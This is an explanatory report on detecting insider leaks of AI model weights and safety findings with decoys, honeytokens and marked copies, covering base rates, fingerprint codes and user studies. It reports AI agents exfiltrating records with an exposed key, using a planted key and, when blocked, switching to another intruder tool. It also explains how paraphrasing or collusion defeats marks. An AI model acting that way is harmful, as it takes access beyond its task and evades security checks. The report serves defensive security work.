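# Detecting Insider Leaks at AI Developers with Planted Canaries

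## What canaries are and what AI developers need to protect

In information security, a canary is anything an organisation plants so that its use or reappearance reveals a leak. Canaries might help AI developers protect two kinds of secret. One is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The other is safety details, meaning unpublished evaluation results, incident reports, safeguard designs and internal debate about safety. Insiders have the easiest route to both. They include employees, contractors, partners, early customers and anyone else with authorised access.

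Suppose an AI company has just trained a new model and written a long evaluation of its dangers. The security team fills a folder with random numbers and names it as if it held the new model's weights. The folder is a decoy because no employee or program has any reason to open it. The team also sends the evaluation to twelve managers, changing a few words of the summary in each copy so that every manager has a marked copy. The head of security suspects one researcher of talking to a rival, and tells that researcher alone that the launch has moved to 9 March, a false date that serves as targeted bait. Within a month, an engineer's account copies the folder at two in the morning, a newspaper prints a sentence whose wording appears only in the seventh manager's copy, and the rival moves its own announcement forward to 8 March.

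The decoy shows that some person or program used the engineer's account to access a file with no legitimate use. The sentence in the newspaper shows that the seventh manager's copy leaked, though someone else may have leaked it after the manager forwarded it or left it on a printer. The rival's change of date is fairly weak evidence of a link between the researcher and an outsider, since companies move launch dates for their own reasons.

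A decoy can be a file, a record or a model checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training). A honeytoken is a decoy made of data, such as a false password, access key or database record. Symantec's *Honeytokens* (2003) gives the example of a hospital that adds a medical record for "John F. Kennedy" to its database. The hospital has no such patient, so an employee who opens the record is probably browsing where they should not. The article also describes planting an email in a finance chief's mailbox that contains a login for a fake financial server. If each executive's mailbox holds a different login, the one an intruder tries shows whose mail the intruder has read, so the decoy also serves as a marked copy.

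Marked copies suit material that people have reason to read. In April 2026, Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) reported that the Centurion Project had used, without authorisation, the copy of the Canadian province's voter list that belonged to another organisation, the Republican Party of Alberta. This kind of identification identifies only the recipient, which here was a whole political party. Models can also be marked. A model fingerprint is a hidden property of a model's weights or behaviour that lets its owner recognise a copy and sometimes tell which recipient had it.

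### Origins of the idea

Long before computers, map-makers drew fictitious towns and roads to catch copyists. *Monitoring Technologies for Mitigating Insider Threats* (Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues, 2009) credits the first decoys in computing to Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how an intruder entered the laboratory's computers in August 1986 and used them to reach military sites. The staff already knew about the break-in, but they needed to keep the intruder connected long enough for telephone technicians to trace the call. They invented files about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, and attached alarms to them. The intruder spent more than an hour reading, and the technicians finished the trace. The trail ended in Hanover, West Germany, according to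 the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*, whose dates put the trap at about January 1987. The intruder had been selling material to the Soviet Union.

The word "honeytoken" came later, in an email of 21 February 2003 by the security specialist Augusto Paes de Barros, which Spitzner (2003) forwarded in *HoneyTokens*. Engineers already used honeypots, computers that exist only for intruders to attack, and de Barros wanted to extend the idea to accounts and documents. Lance Spitzner, who promoted honeypots, argued in the same thread that their main merit was raising few alerts. As an illustration, not a measurement, he said a honeypot might raise five or ten alerts a day where ordinary detection systems might raise 5,000.

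The use of marked copies developed separately, in espionage. The name "canary trap" comes from Tom Clancy's novel *Patriot Games* (1987), though intelligence agencies had already used the method for years, and British officers called one form of it a "barium meal". In the novel, each summary paragraph of a secret paper has six versions, and each of the 96 numbered copies combines them differently. The paragraphs are deliberately lurid so that reporters will quote them word for word. If the versions are spread evenly, one quoted paragraph narrows the 96 copies to about 16, a second to about three, and a third usually to a single copy.

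AI researchers also use "canary" in an unrelated sense, for a marker string placed in a set of test questions. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a unique string in its files so that developers can filter them out of training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string. Their training data must therefore have included text containing it, though that text may have been a blog post about the tests rather than the tests themselves. The string can't identify a leaker, because it was public from the start.

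### How weights and safety details leak

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the danger that anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's protections. Stealing the weights means moving a very large file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and a thief would need more than two days to copy it over a connection capped at ten megabytes a second. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun to use this size as a defence. It limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold weights, and it expects eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish before the company noticed.

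Few people need to move model weight files. Under the controls that Anthropic described that month, an employee who wants access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Decoys suit weight files because an employee who copies one outside the approved route has few innocent explanations. In an October 2024 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties security measures to the capabilities of its models, Anthropic (2023) listed plans for research tools that work without direct access to weights, and for honeypots "including fake model weights". By May 2025 it reported using honeypots for monitoring, but did not describe what they contained or had caught.

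Some developers' weights were still on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on the highest security level that the research organisation RAND defined for AI weights. A decoy in the data centre does not protect a real copy on a laptop. Thiergart also said that algorithmic secrets, the methods a developer uses to train its models, are harder to secure than weights because the whole secret may be a couple of lines of code.

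A safety finding can be even smaller. It may be a single sentence, such as "The new model behaves better when it recognises a test", which an employee can read once and repeat in conversation. No file has to move, so a limit on outgoing data would not slow the leak and a decoy file would not detect it.

Safety details also circulate widely, for good reasons. Anthropic redacted passages in the public version of its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), but its technical employees could generally read them, as could METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share unredacted risk reports with all staff of regular clearance. The company then reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees. When 200 people can legitimately read a report, a list of who opened it does little to identify who leaked it.

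When copies of a document are marked by differences in wording, a paraphrase by the leaker or the reporter destroys the mark. A mark can survive paraphrasing if the copies differ in a fact, such as a model's failure rate given as 12% in one copy and 13% in another, but then some of the company's own staff are working from wrong safety figures. Targeted bait about safety has a similar drawback, since the recipient may change an experiment because of it or warn colleagues about a danger that does not exist.

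### Kinds of insider

A recruited spy works for a foreign state or a rival while staying in the job, can take a little at a time, and has reason to expect traps. Developers may fear this insider most, but designers of canaries promise the least protection against one. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats its security standard for model weights had to withstand. Bowen and colleagues, who designed decoy documents for offices, also excluded the malicious system administrator, who controls the alarms, and called the case an open problem.

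An employee leaving for a rival is easier to catch. They may copy whole folders in their last weeks on the job, and a bulk copy includes decoys along with the real files.

A press source gives a reporter documents or an account of events. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, a board or, sometimes, the press. The report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids retaliation for it. The same person can be both a press source and a whistleblower. If a marked memo appears in a newspaper, the mark can identify a recipient in either case, but it doesn't show whether that recipient had a right to disclose the memo. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation for reports that the company has broken its own safety rules, and in February 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches. An employee who uses such a channel may well have opened sensitive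 files first to check the facts.

Some insiders leak without meaning to. A researcher may tell an outside evaluator more than the contract allows, and if the evaluator already receives confidential material by agreement, neither may notice the breach. An attacker may also steal an employee's password or infect their laptop, so that the logs record the attacker's actions under the employee's name. Bowen and colleagues call this attacker a masquerader and use "traitor" only for an insider who misuses their own credentials. Anthropic lists compromised employee devices among the main routes to its model weights.

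Contractors complicate leak detection because they work on another firm's premises and under its managers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key (a credential that lets software use a model) and ran Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks, but nobody took model weights. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, although a fake API key is among the simplest honeytokens to plant.

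The largest group, according to Bowen and colleagues, is innocent insiders who break a rule by mistake. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible for any office where people search shared drives. An alert set off by someone who is not leaking anything, such as one of these insiders, is a false alarm. How far to trust an alert depends on the rate of false alarms and on the base rate, which is the share of the people being monitored who are leaking.

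### From alarm to intent

When a decoy triggers an alarm, investigators have to trace the alarm to a log, the log to an account, and the account to a person, and then work out that person's intent. The investigation can fail at any of these steps.

Bowen and colleagues built documents that could trigger an alarm at four moments: when a program opens the document and a hidden beacon contacts a server, when a scanner on the computer finds a hidden mark in memory, when the document crosses the network on its way out, and when someone tries a false login that the document contains. A login attempt is stronger evidence than a beacon signal, because backup software may open a file that no person has read, while anyone who tries the false login must have read the document or searched its contents. The researchers mainly evaluated the false logins, which they monitored on their local systems, at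 Gmail and at a bank.

The log must then tie the trigger to a time, a machine and an account. Recorded times can be wrong. At Berkeley, Stoll found that the clock used for the accounting files had drifted by several minutes and the clock used for the network records by several hours. An investigator who matched those records against door badges or work shifts could have blamed the wrong employee.

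Identifying the person behind the account was even harder. The Berkeley staff first suspected a student prankster at the nearby university, so they could not make sense of clues that pointed abroad, such as German passwords. One early trace led to a modem at a defence contractor in Virginia, whose network let any user dial out. If the inquiry had ended there, investigators would have suspected the contractor's staff.

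With the other two kinds of canary, the investigation starts later in this sequence. A marked copy can be traced to its recipient, and the investigator then has to find out who else could have seen it. An investigator using a targeted bait already has a named suspect, and the case against that person depends on whether the outsider could have received the false information by another path or guessed it.

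Investigators need separate evidence to establish intent. Symantec acknowledges that a person who copies a decoy research plan may be a "confused employee" or someone knowingly after secrets, and recommends other measures to decide which. Stoll got such evidence partly by luck and partly by design. His false files offered further documents by post from a fictitious secretary, and a few months later someone in the United States wrote to her asking for classified information. The contents of the files had evidently passed from the intruder in Germany to a contact in America, so Stoll concluded that the case was attempted espionage. Investigators at an AI developer will often know only that someone opened a file. If a researcher opens a decoy labelled as a suppressed safety evaluation, the log entry is the same whether the researcher meant to sell it, report a danger to a regulator or find out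 whether the rumours about it were true.

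## Theory: how much a canary can detect and how often an alarm is wrong

Before planting a decoy, a developer can estimate the chance that a leaker will touch it and the chance that a person who touches it is a leaker. AI developers have not published the figures needed for these estimates, so the examples here use assumed round numbers. The examples mainly show which assumptions change the estimates most.

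### The chance of touching a decoy

Suppose a shared drive holds N files, d of them decoys, and an insider opens k files at random. The chance that the first file is genuine is 1 − d/N. On a large drive, opening one file hardly changes the mix of the rest, so the chance that all k files are genuine is about (1 − d/N)^k. The insider therefore touches at least one decoy with a probability of about

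1 − (1 − d/N)^k

With 100 decoys among 10,000 files, someone who opens 50 files has about a 39% chance of touching a decoy. Other values give:

| Decoys as a share of all files | Opens 1 file | Opens 10 files | Opens 50 files | Opens 300 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |

The formula suits an employee who searches widely or copies files in bulk before leaving, but not a researcher who wants one evaluation that they helped to write. Setting k = 1 for that researcher gives a 1% chance of touching a decoy, but even that assumes they choose a file at random. If p₁ is the chance that the first file an insider opens is a decoy, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on, the chance of touching a decoy is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k). Someone who goes straight to a file they already know has p₁ = 0, however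 many decoys are elsewhere on the drive.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, saw this happen with an AI agent, a language model that can take actions on a computer. The agent had to extract records from a mock company server. A debugging page exposed the real access key, and Ghifiardi had planted decoys elsewhere, including a backup file with a fake key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent read the real key and exported the records in six requests without opening a decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on the debugging page with a fake one, and a second model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. Both models were small, with under ten billion weights.

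In the same experiment, removing the real key without planting a fake one also prevented all 20 thefts, so the decoy added detection but no extra protection. A developer could similarly leave a fake checkpoint where a thief would expect the real weights. Doing this with safety reports is much harder, because the staff who need the real report would find the fake.

Designers of decoys try to make them attractive so that an insider is more likely to pick one. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) recommends that a decoy's text match the topics of the real documents, so that someone searching for those topics will find it. Suppose 1% of the files are decoys and an insider picks 50 files. If the insider is ten times as likely to pick a given decoy as a given real file, the chance of picking at least one decoy rises from 39% to about 99%. If the insider is wary and only a tenth as likely to pick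 a decoy, the chance falls to about 5%. A wary insider could, for example, open only files that colleagues have cited or edited.

In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues call a decoy "perfect" if an adversary trying to tell it from a real document picks the real one only half the time. They add that a decoy may not need to be so believable. An insider often has to open a file to judge it, and opening it raises the alarm, so an interesting file name may be enough.

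A high density of decoys also helps. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes an experiment in which students played bankers. Fake requests made up 20% of the loan list and helped detect all the misused loans. Few companies would accept a drive on which 20% of the safety reports were false.

### Base rates

Even if a canary rarely gives a false alarm, most of its alarms can be false when very few people are leaking. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why with a medical example. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99% of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it also gives a positive result for 9,999 who are well. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most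 people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm for one innocent record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it raises a false alarm for one in 1,000, only about 2% are true. Missed intrusions lower the share of true alarms much less. A detector that catches only 70% of intrusions, with one false alarm per 100,000 innocent records, is still right in about 58% of its alarms.

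For canaries, it is more useful to count people than log records. Let b be the base rate of leakers, t the share of leakers who touch a decoy, and f the share of innocent staff who touch one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a person who touches a decoy is a leaker is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

If 5,000 people at a company can reach the drive, 5 of them are leaking, and decoys catch 40% of leakers, then two leakers set off alarms. If 1% of the 4,995 innocent staff also touch a decoy, the company flags about 50 of them, and only 2 of the 52 people flagged, or about 4%, are leakers. At 0.1%, it flags about 5 innocent people, and 2 of the 7 flagged, or about 29%, are leakers. For half of the people flagged to be leakers, only about 0.04% of innocent staff, or two people, could touch a decoy.

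These percentages must be stated for a given period of time. If each innocent employee has an independent 1% chance of touching a decoy each month, about 11% of them, or more than 560 people, will have touched one within a year. A security team that keeps every alarm on file would eventually have false alarms recorded against a large part of the company.

The base rate is higher when the company knows that someone in a small group has leaked something. Suppose a newspaper prints a passage from a report that only 20 people could read, and one of them leaked it. The base rate among them is 5%, fifty times higher than in the company as a whole. If the leaker still has a 40% chance of touching a decoy and each innocent person a 1% chance, someone in that group who touches one has about a 68% chance of being the leaker. But a person who leaks a report they were allowed to read may have had no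 reason to explore the drive. If such a leaker has a 5% chance of touching a decoy, the 68% drops to about 21%.

The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that someone is innocent. In the 5,000-person example, 99% of innocent staff trigger no alarm, but 60% of leakers also trigger none.

Axelsson also noted that no one had tested how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, but research in power stations and factories suggested that operators would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. The paper proposes policies that specify how long to wait before responding.

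A company can also wait for a second touch before raising an alarm. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models insiders who touch decoys at irregular times, with different rates for malicious and innocent people. In the simplest version, a person is as likely to return to an old decoy as to open a new one. If someone touches decoys r times on average during the monitoring period, the chance of at least one touch is 1 − e^(−r), and the chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−r)(1 + r).

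If the company flagged people only after two touches, a leaker with a 40% chance of one touch would have about a 9% chance of being flagged, and an innocent employee with a 1% chance of one touch would have about a 0.005% chance. Across the 5,000 staff, this rule would flag an average of 0.47 leakers and 0.25 innocent people. About two-thirds of the people flagged would be leakers, compared with 4% under a one-touch rule, but the company would miss nine leakers in ten. Nearly tripling the number of decoys would bring the chance of catching a leaker back to 40%, and the rule would still flag only about two innocent people on average.

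That improvement assumes that each innocent touch is a separate accident. A search program that opens one decoy will probably open all of them, in which case the second touch adds no information. Mehrani and colleagues allow for different rates of repeat visits and find that the benefit of a higher threshold can disappear once a company adds decoys, or watches for longer, to restore its detection rate. They also find that responding to the first touch can be better when an undetected insider would do much more harm than a false accusation. Model weights probably meet that condition, since a developer can't take back a stolen copy and can pause a suspicious transfer without accusing anyone. For a safety report, the response is more likely to be an interview, which can harm an innocent employee even if it clears them.

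### Innocent triggers

Papers on decoys often assume that f is close to zero. *PHANTOM* (2026), which proposes a way to generate convincing honeytokens, calls any contact with a genuine decoy "an unambiguous policy violation". This assumes that only a person with a bad reason would open the file, but computers routinely open files automatically.

Search indexing is a common cause of false alarms. *Windows.Detection.Honeyfiles*, a decoy tool that Gittins and Green wrote for the computer-monitoring system Velociraptor, ignores the Windows search indexer and the Windows file browser by default. This prevents many false alarms, but the tool probably also misses an insider who copies a decoy by dragging it to another folder, because the file browser carries out that copy.

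File previews cause the same problem. According to Rapid7's *Honey Files*, the documentation for a commercial decoy product, previews are "indistinguishable from intentional file openings", so an employee who browses a folder with previews on can set off an alarm without meaning to open anything. Rapid7 suggests moving decoys to folders that staff are unlikely to browse. That would reduce f but also t, since a leaker who browses would not find the decoys either.

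Backup jobs and routine administrative scripts can also set off decoys, according to NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on machine accounts. The group considers placing decoys where such programs run the most common mistake. Security staff also set off alarms when they test decoys. Rapid7 instructs administrators to test a new decoy by compressing its folder from another computer, which raises a real alert under the tester's name. Broadcom acknowledges some false positives from the decoys its Carbon Black Cloud uses to catch ransomware. These decoys are visible on users' computers because some ransomware skips hidden files.

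A company can exclude most of these programs by name once it has found them. False alarms from curious employees are harder to prevent, because the qualities that attract a thief also attract them. Bowen and colleagues warn that a more enticing or believable decoy is more likely to confuse a legitimate user. They want the owner of the files to easily recognize decoys that an intruder can't. That is possible on one person's laptop, where the owner can learn which files are fake, but not on a drive that 5,000 people share, because any sign that warned innocent staff would also warn the leakers among them.

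AI agents may now be the most important innocent trigger. Employees use them to search internal files, write code and prepare summaries, and an agent can read far more files than a person would. An agent asked to summarise the drive's files on a model's safety might open 300 of them. If 1% of files are decoys and the agent encounters them at the rate expected by chance, it has a 95% chance of opening at least one. If 50 of the 5,000 staff give an agent such a task in the same month, about 48 of them will appear in the alarm log, which is enough by itself to raise f to about 1%.

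Agents can use honeytokens, in addition to opening decoy files. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent playing a legitimate user had the correct key in its instructions. It read the debugging page anyway, used the planted key instead of its own, and lost access to the server. In another trial, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the planted key and didn't use it. One trial of each kind is too few to estimate how often agents make this mistake. Still, the result weakens the argument that using a false password is much stronger evidence than opening a file, because an agent might try a stray password by accident, which a person would rarely do. Ghifiardi recommends temporary responses, such as blocking the account for 15 minutes.

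Data from ordinary workplaces suggests the same, though it covers intruder alarms in general, not decoys. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of alerts in June 2026 from the company's customers' Windows computers. Coding agents set off Sophos's rules for catching intruders. The largest group of blocked actions, 56% when counted by machine, involved access to stored credentials. In one case, an agent was blocked while trying to download a normal installer and switched to another tool that intruders also use.

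Companies that sell decoys have begun to treat AI agents both as something to catch and as a source of unwanted alerts. Thinkst's *one for all the models out there* (2026) describes a bait file that looks like a list of tools for an AI agent and raises an alert if an "overly-curious agent" connects to the server named in the file. Tracebit writes that an organisation's own approved coding agents will eventually set off a decoy, and calls those alerts noise. Its product labels each alert involving AI activity by whether the agent was approved. The label helps separate accidents from outside intrusions, but a leaker inside the company can use an approved agent too.

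Decoys may still produce far fewer alerts than ordinary intrusion detection, as their early promoters argued. But the share of innocent staff who touch a decoy matters more to an employer, and these sources show only that it is above zero. Before acting on any alarm, a developer could measure that share by planting decoys for a few months and checking who and what opens them.

### Marked copies as a code

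Suppose a company marks copies of a document by varying the wording in certain places, with two options for each, such as "however" or "but". One place divides the recipients into two groups, two places divide them into four, and m places can distinguish 2^m recipients. Twelve places are enough for 4,096 people and thirteen for 8,192, so a company with 5,000 recipients needs thirteen.

Thirteen variations are the minimum, and they are enough only if the investigator recovers all of them. A newspaper quotation containing one variation leaves about 2,500 people under suspicion, and one containing five leaves about 156. A company that expects short quotations therefore has to repeat the code throughout the document.

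The code is much weaker if two recipients' copies are compared. A reporter with two sources could do this without the sources conspiring. If the company assigned the codes at random, two copies will usually differ in about six or seven of the thirteen places, and whoever has both copies can choose either version at each of those places. Six differences allow 64 mixtures, including the two original copies. Since 5,000 of the 8,192 possible codes are assigned, about 38 of the other 62 mixtures will exactly match an innocent colleague's copy, and leaking one of these would frame that colleague even if the leakers don't know who it is.

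In *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998), Dan Boneh and James Shaw assumed that colluders can alter a mark only where their copies differ, since they can't see it anywhere else. Even with that restriction, they proved that no code can identify a colluder with complete certainty once there are three or more recipients and two of them may collude. This is because any two of three recipients could produce a copy that uses the majority version of the three at every place. Where their own copies agree, they already have the majority version, and where their copies differ, they can choose it. An investigator who finds this copy can't rule out any of the three pairs, and no one person belongs to all of them.

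Boneh and Shaw's answer was to accept a small chance of error, ε, and add many more marks. For four recipients, the company sorts the marked places into three groups, scatters the places across the document and keeps the grouping secret. The copies look like this:

| Recipient | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | B |
| 4 | A | A | A |

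Recipient 2 is the only person whose copy has different versions in groups 1 and 2. Without that copy, colluders can't tell which of these places belong to which group, so version B should appear about equally often in both. A difference too large to be chance implicates recipient 2. A similar comparison of groups 2 and 3 tests recipient 3. Any B in group 1 must have come from recipient 1, and any A in group 3 from recipient 4. Keeping the chance of a false accusation below 0.1% takes 288 places in each group, or 864 in total for four recipients. For larger numbers of recipients, Boneh and Shaw combined many of these small codes. The combined code's length grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of colluders.

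Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003). For each place in the document, the company picks a secret probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient version B with that probability. When a copy leaks, the investigator looks at the places where the leaked copy has version B. At each one, a recipient who was given B gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a recipient who was given A loses √(p/(1 − p)). A match therefore adds more points when version B is rarer. An innocent recipient's score averages zero however the colluders mix their copies. Colluders tend to score well above zero, and the investigator accuses only people who score above a fixed threshold.

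For n recipients and up to c colluders, Tardos's code needs 100c² × ln(n/ε) places, with the logarithm rounded up. Here ε limits the chance of accusing any innocent recipient at all. Tardos also proved that no code can do fundamentally better than growth with the square of c, though later designs reduced the factor of 100 to about five for very large groups of colluders. With 5,000 recipients and a 0.1% limit on false accusation, the original constructions need approximately these numbers of marked places:

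| Colluders the code must withstand | Boneh and Shaw | Tardos |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87,000 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 510,000 | 14,400 |
| 5 | 4,600,000 | 40,000 |

The guarantee holds only up to the number of colluders the company planned for. It also fails if a leaker can change marks that are the same in every copy, for example by rewriting the text. The placement of the marks determines whether a document can carry thousands of them and whether they survive until someone reads the leaked copy.

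### Where marks sit in text and what destroys them

A company can hide marks in a text's spacing, invisible characters, letters, wording or figures. A spacing mark can be as simple as using one or two spaces after a full stop, a method Elon Musk has said Tesla used on staff emails. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character on a computer, offers less visible options. It includes several kinds of space that look alike, characters with no width, and Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones in most fonts.

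Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, tested marks of these kinds in 100 documents each. Their system lets an AI service recognise a confidential document when someone uploads it, but an investigator could read the same marks in a leaked file. They also tested a mark in a document's wording. A small language model, GPT-2, writes a new document, and a secret code determines which of the likely words it uses at each step. The percentages below are the share of documents from which they could still recover the identifier.

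| What happens to the text | Special spaces | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters | Generated wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing unusual spaces with ordinary ones | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Removing formatting characters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing look-alike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Removing all characters outside plain ASCII | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
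| Removing punctuation and capitals | 100% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing by an AI model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Retyping a memo from the screen should remove hidden characters much as conversion to ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, does. The typist presses ordinary keys, so special spaces, invisible characters and Cyrillic letters all disappear. A mark in the wording remains if the typist copies accurately. However, the mark in the generated wording could not be decoded after capitals and punctuation were removed, even though the words stayed the same, because the decoder has to reproduce GPT-2's choices exactly.

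The AI paraphrase destroyed every mark. This is an easy defence for a leaker, since any chatbot can reword a memo in seconds, and many reporters paraphrase anyway to protect their sources. Combining several marks doesn't help against paraphrasing, and some combinations make the identifier easier to destroy by other means. When Raz and colleagues combined invisible characters, look-alike letters and generated wording, the identifier survived deliberate removal of hidden characters in 97% of documents. Adding special spaces reduced the survival rate to zero, because the clean-up deleted those spaces and joined words together, so the decoder could no longer track its position in the text.

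Chance matches are not a serious concern. The researchers ran their decoders on unmarked documents 800 times and found no false match, and they estimated the chance of a random match with a list of ten million identifiers at less than one in 10^31. If a company accuses the wrong person based on such a mark, it is probably because somebody else had the recipient's copy.

A more basic limitation of generated wording is that it works only when the model writes the document from scratch, so it can mark a decoy but not an existing safety evaluation. To mark a real report by its wording, an editor has to find places where two phrasings mean the same thing. A 40-page report has perhaps 1,000 sentences, so one variation per sentence would provide enough places to repeat a thirteen-place code many times, but far fewer than the 6,400 that Tardos's original code needs to withstand two colluders.

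Replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes could fit all 6,400 marks into about 3,000 words, because between 35% and 40% of the characters in English prose have a suitable look-alike. But among the marks tested, those with enough room for a collusion-resistant code are also the easiest to erase. A leaker can replace every Cyrillic letter with a Latin one, including those that are the same in every copy, which breaks the assumption the code depends on.

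### Marks in the figures of a safety report

A difference in a figure, such as a failure rate of 12% in one copy and 13% in another, can survive both retyping and paraphrasing. But safety reports are often written to convey such figures, and changing them would give some readers the wrong result.

Suppose the company uses thirteen figures, each with a true and a false version, to tell 5,000 recipients apart. The average copy then contains six or seven false figures, and at most one recipient has a fully correct report. If the company delays a launch when the failure rate exceeds 12.5%, and the two versions of that rate fall on either side of the threshold, about half the readers will think the model has passed and half will think it has failed. They may argue about the launch without realising that they have read different numbers.

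The false figures also have to agree with the related data. A failure rate of 12% in 400 trials means 48 failures, and 13% means 52, so the company has to alter the tables, the charts and perhaps the test logs as well. Otherwise, a careful reader will notice the discrepancy and may reasonably suspect tampering. But these changes also make the false figure harder to find later, after staff have copied it into a risk assessment or sent it to an outside evaluator. Bowen and colleagues similarly warn that decoys in general can "pollute authentic data" and hinder its legitimate use.

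A leak makes the problem worse. If a newspaper prints the false 13%, the company can either leave the error uncorrected or correct it and reveal the trap. An employee who took the same copy to a regulator in good faith would be reporting a wrong number, which the company could use to discredit the report. Even a complete and secret list of the alterations wouldn't fully solve this, because outsiders would have to trust the company about which version was true.

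A company can mark figures more safely by varying how it presents them. One copy can give the rate as 12% and another as 48 out of 400, or two copies can list the same results in a different order. Every reader then has correct information, and the company does not have to falsify its own safety record to trace a leak. The mark is weaker, however, because a reporter may convert one form into the other.

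## Experiments with people: do insiders open decoy files?

How well a decoy works depends on the share of leakers who touch it and the share of innocent staff who do. Researchers have measured both in experiments, many of them at Columbia University. In most of these experiments, volunteers play the thief. Ben Salem and Stolfo, in *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies*, explain that data from real breaches are scarce because few organisations admit to them, fearing legal liability and a fall in market value.

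The volunteers have usually never seen the files before, so they resemble an intruder who has stolen an employee's password and has to search for anything valuable. An employee who leaks from their own project already knows the files. Papers on decoys often call both of these people insiders. For example, *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen et al., 2009) tested its decoys on strangers from internet forums.

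### What makes a good decoy

Bowen and colleagues defined the properties that a decoy should have. An ideal decoy would meet all of these definitions:

| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| Believable | An adversary who sees the decoy beside a real document picks the real one only half the time |
| Enticing | The adversary is as likely to choose the decoy as a document they actually want |
| Conspicuous | Few actions, such as clicks or searches, bring the decoy into view (a file on the desktop needs none) |
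| Detectable | Any use of the decoy raises an alarm |
| Variable | Someone who has already identified many decoys still can't recognise the next one |
| Non-interfering | Legitimate users reach their real documents as reliably as they did before |
| Differentiable | The owner of the files can always tell the decoy from a real document |

Ben Salem (2012), in *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, adds shelf life, since a decoy can go out of date, and argues that the importance of each property depends on whether the thief is an intruder or an employee. An intruder has no right to be on the computer, so opening a decoy is enough evidence, even if the intruder then sees that the file is fake. An employee may be allowed in the folder, so stronger evidence comes only when they copy the file out or use what it contains, which they will do only if they believe it is real. Ben Salem therefore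 ranks believability last for catching intruders, behind detectability, conspicuousness, enticement and non-interference, but considers it very important for catching employees.

### Strangers on a baited computer

For their test, Bowen and colleagues set up several virtual computers on the university network with accounts for three fictitious people. They filled the accounts with a total of 50 to 100 files copied from real ones, changed the names to match, and added several decoys with titles such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card". The decoys contained logins for Gmail and university accounts that the researchers monitored.

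The researchers first hoped to attract the attackers who constantly try common passwords on university computers, but these attackers only wanted to add the machines to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The researchers then posted messages on forums and chat channels that seemed to come from a novice who had carelessly included a computer's address, username and password. Twenty people logged in during the first week.

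Almost all of the 20 visitors viewed a decoy among their first few files, but only five set off an alarm. Three alarms came from attempts to use a Gmail login found in a decoy, one from a visitor who changed the password of a bait Gmail account, and one from an attempt to use a university login. Alarms were much rarer than viewings because a visitor could raise one only by using a password. The researchers had left beacons out of the decoys because the computers had no programs that could display documents containing beacons. Some visitors were probably curious and would never have used a password, but the researchers could not tell how many, so five out of 20 is probably too low an estimate for thieves.

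The researchers tested the beacons separately by asking internet users to open documents containing them. The server received a signal in 21 of 26 trials. Four of the five failures involved programs other than Adobe's reader or Microsoft Word, such as Google Docs and OpenOffice. A thief could therefore avoid this alarm, perhaps without meaning to, by opening the decoy in a different program.

### Owners and simulated intruders

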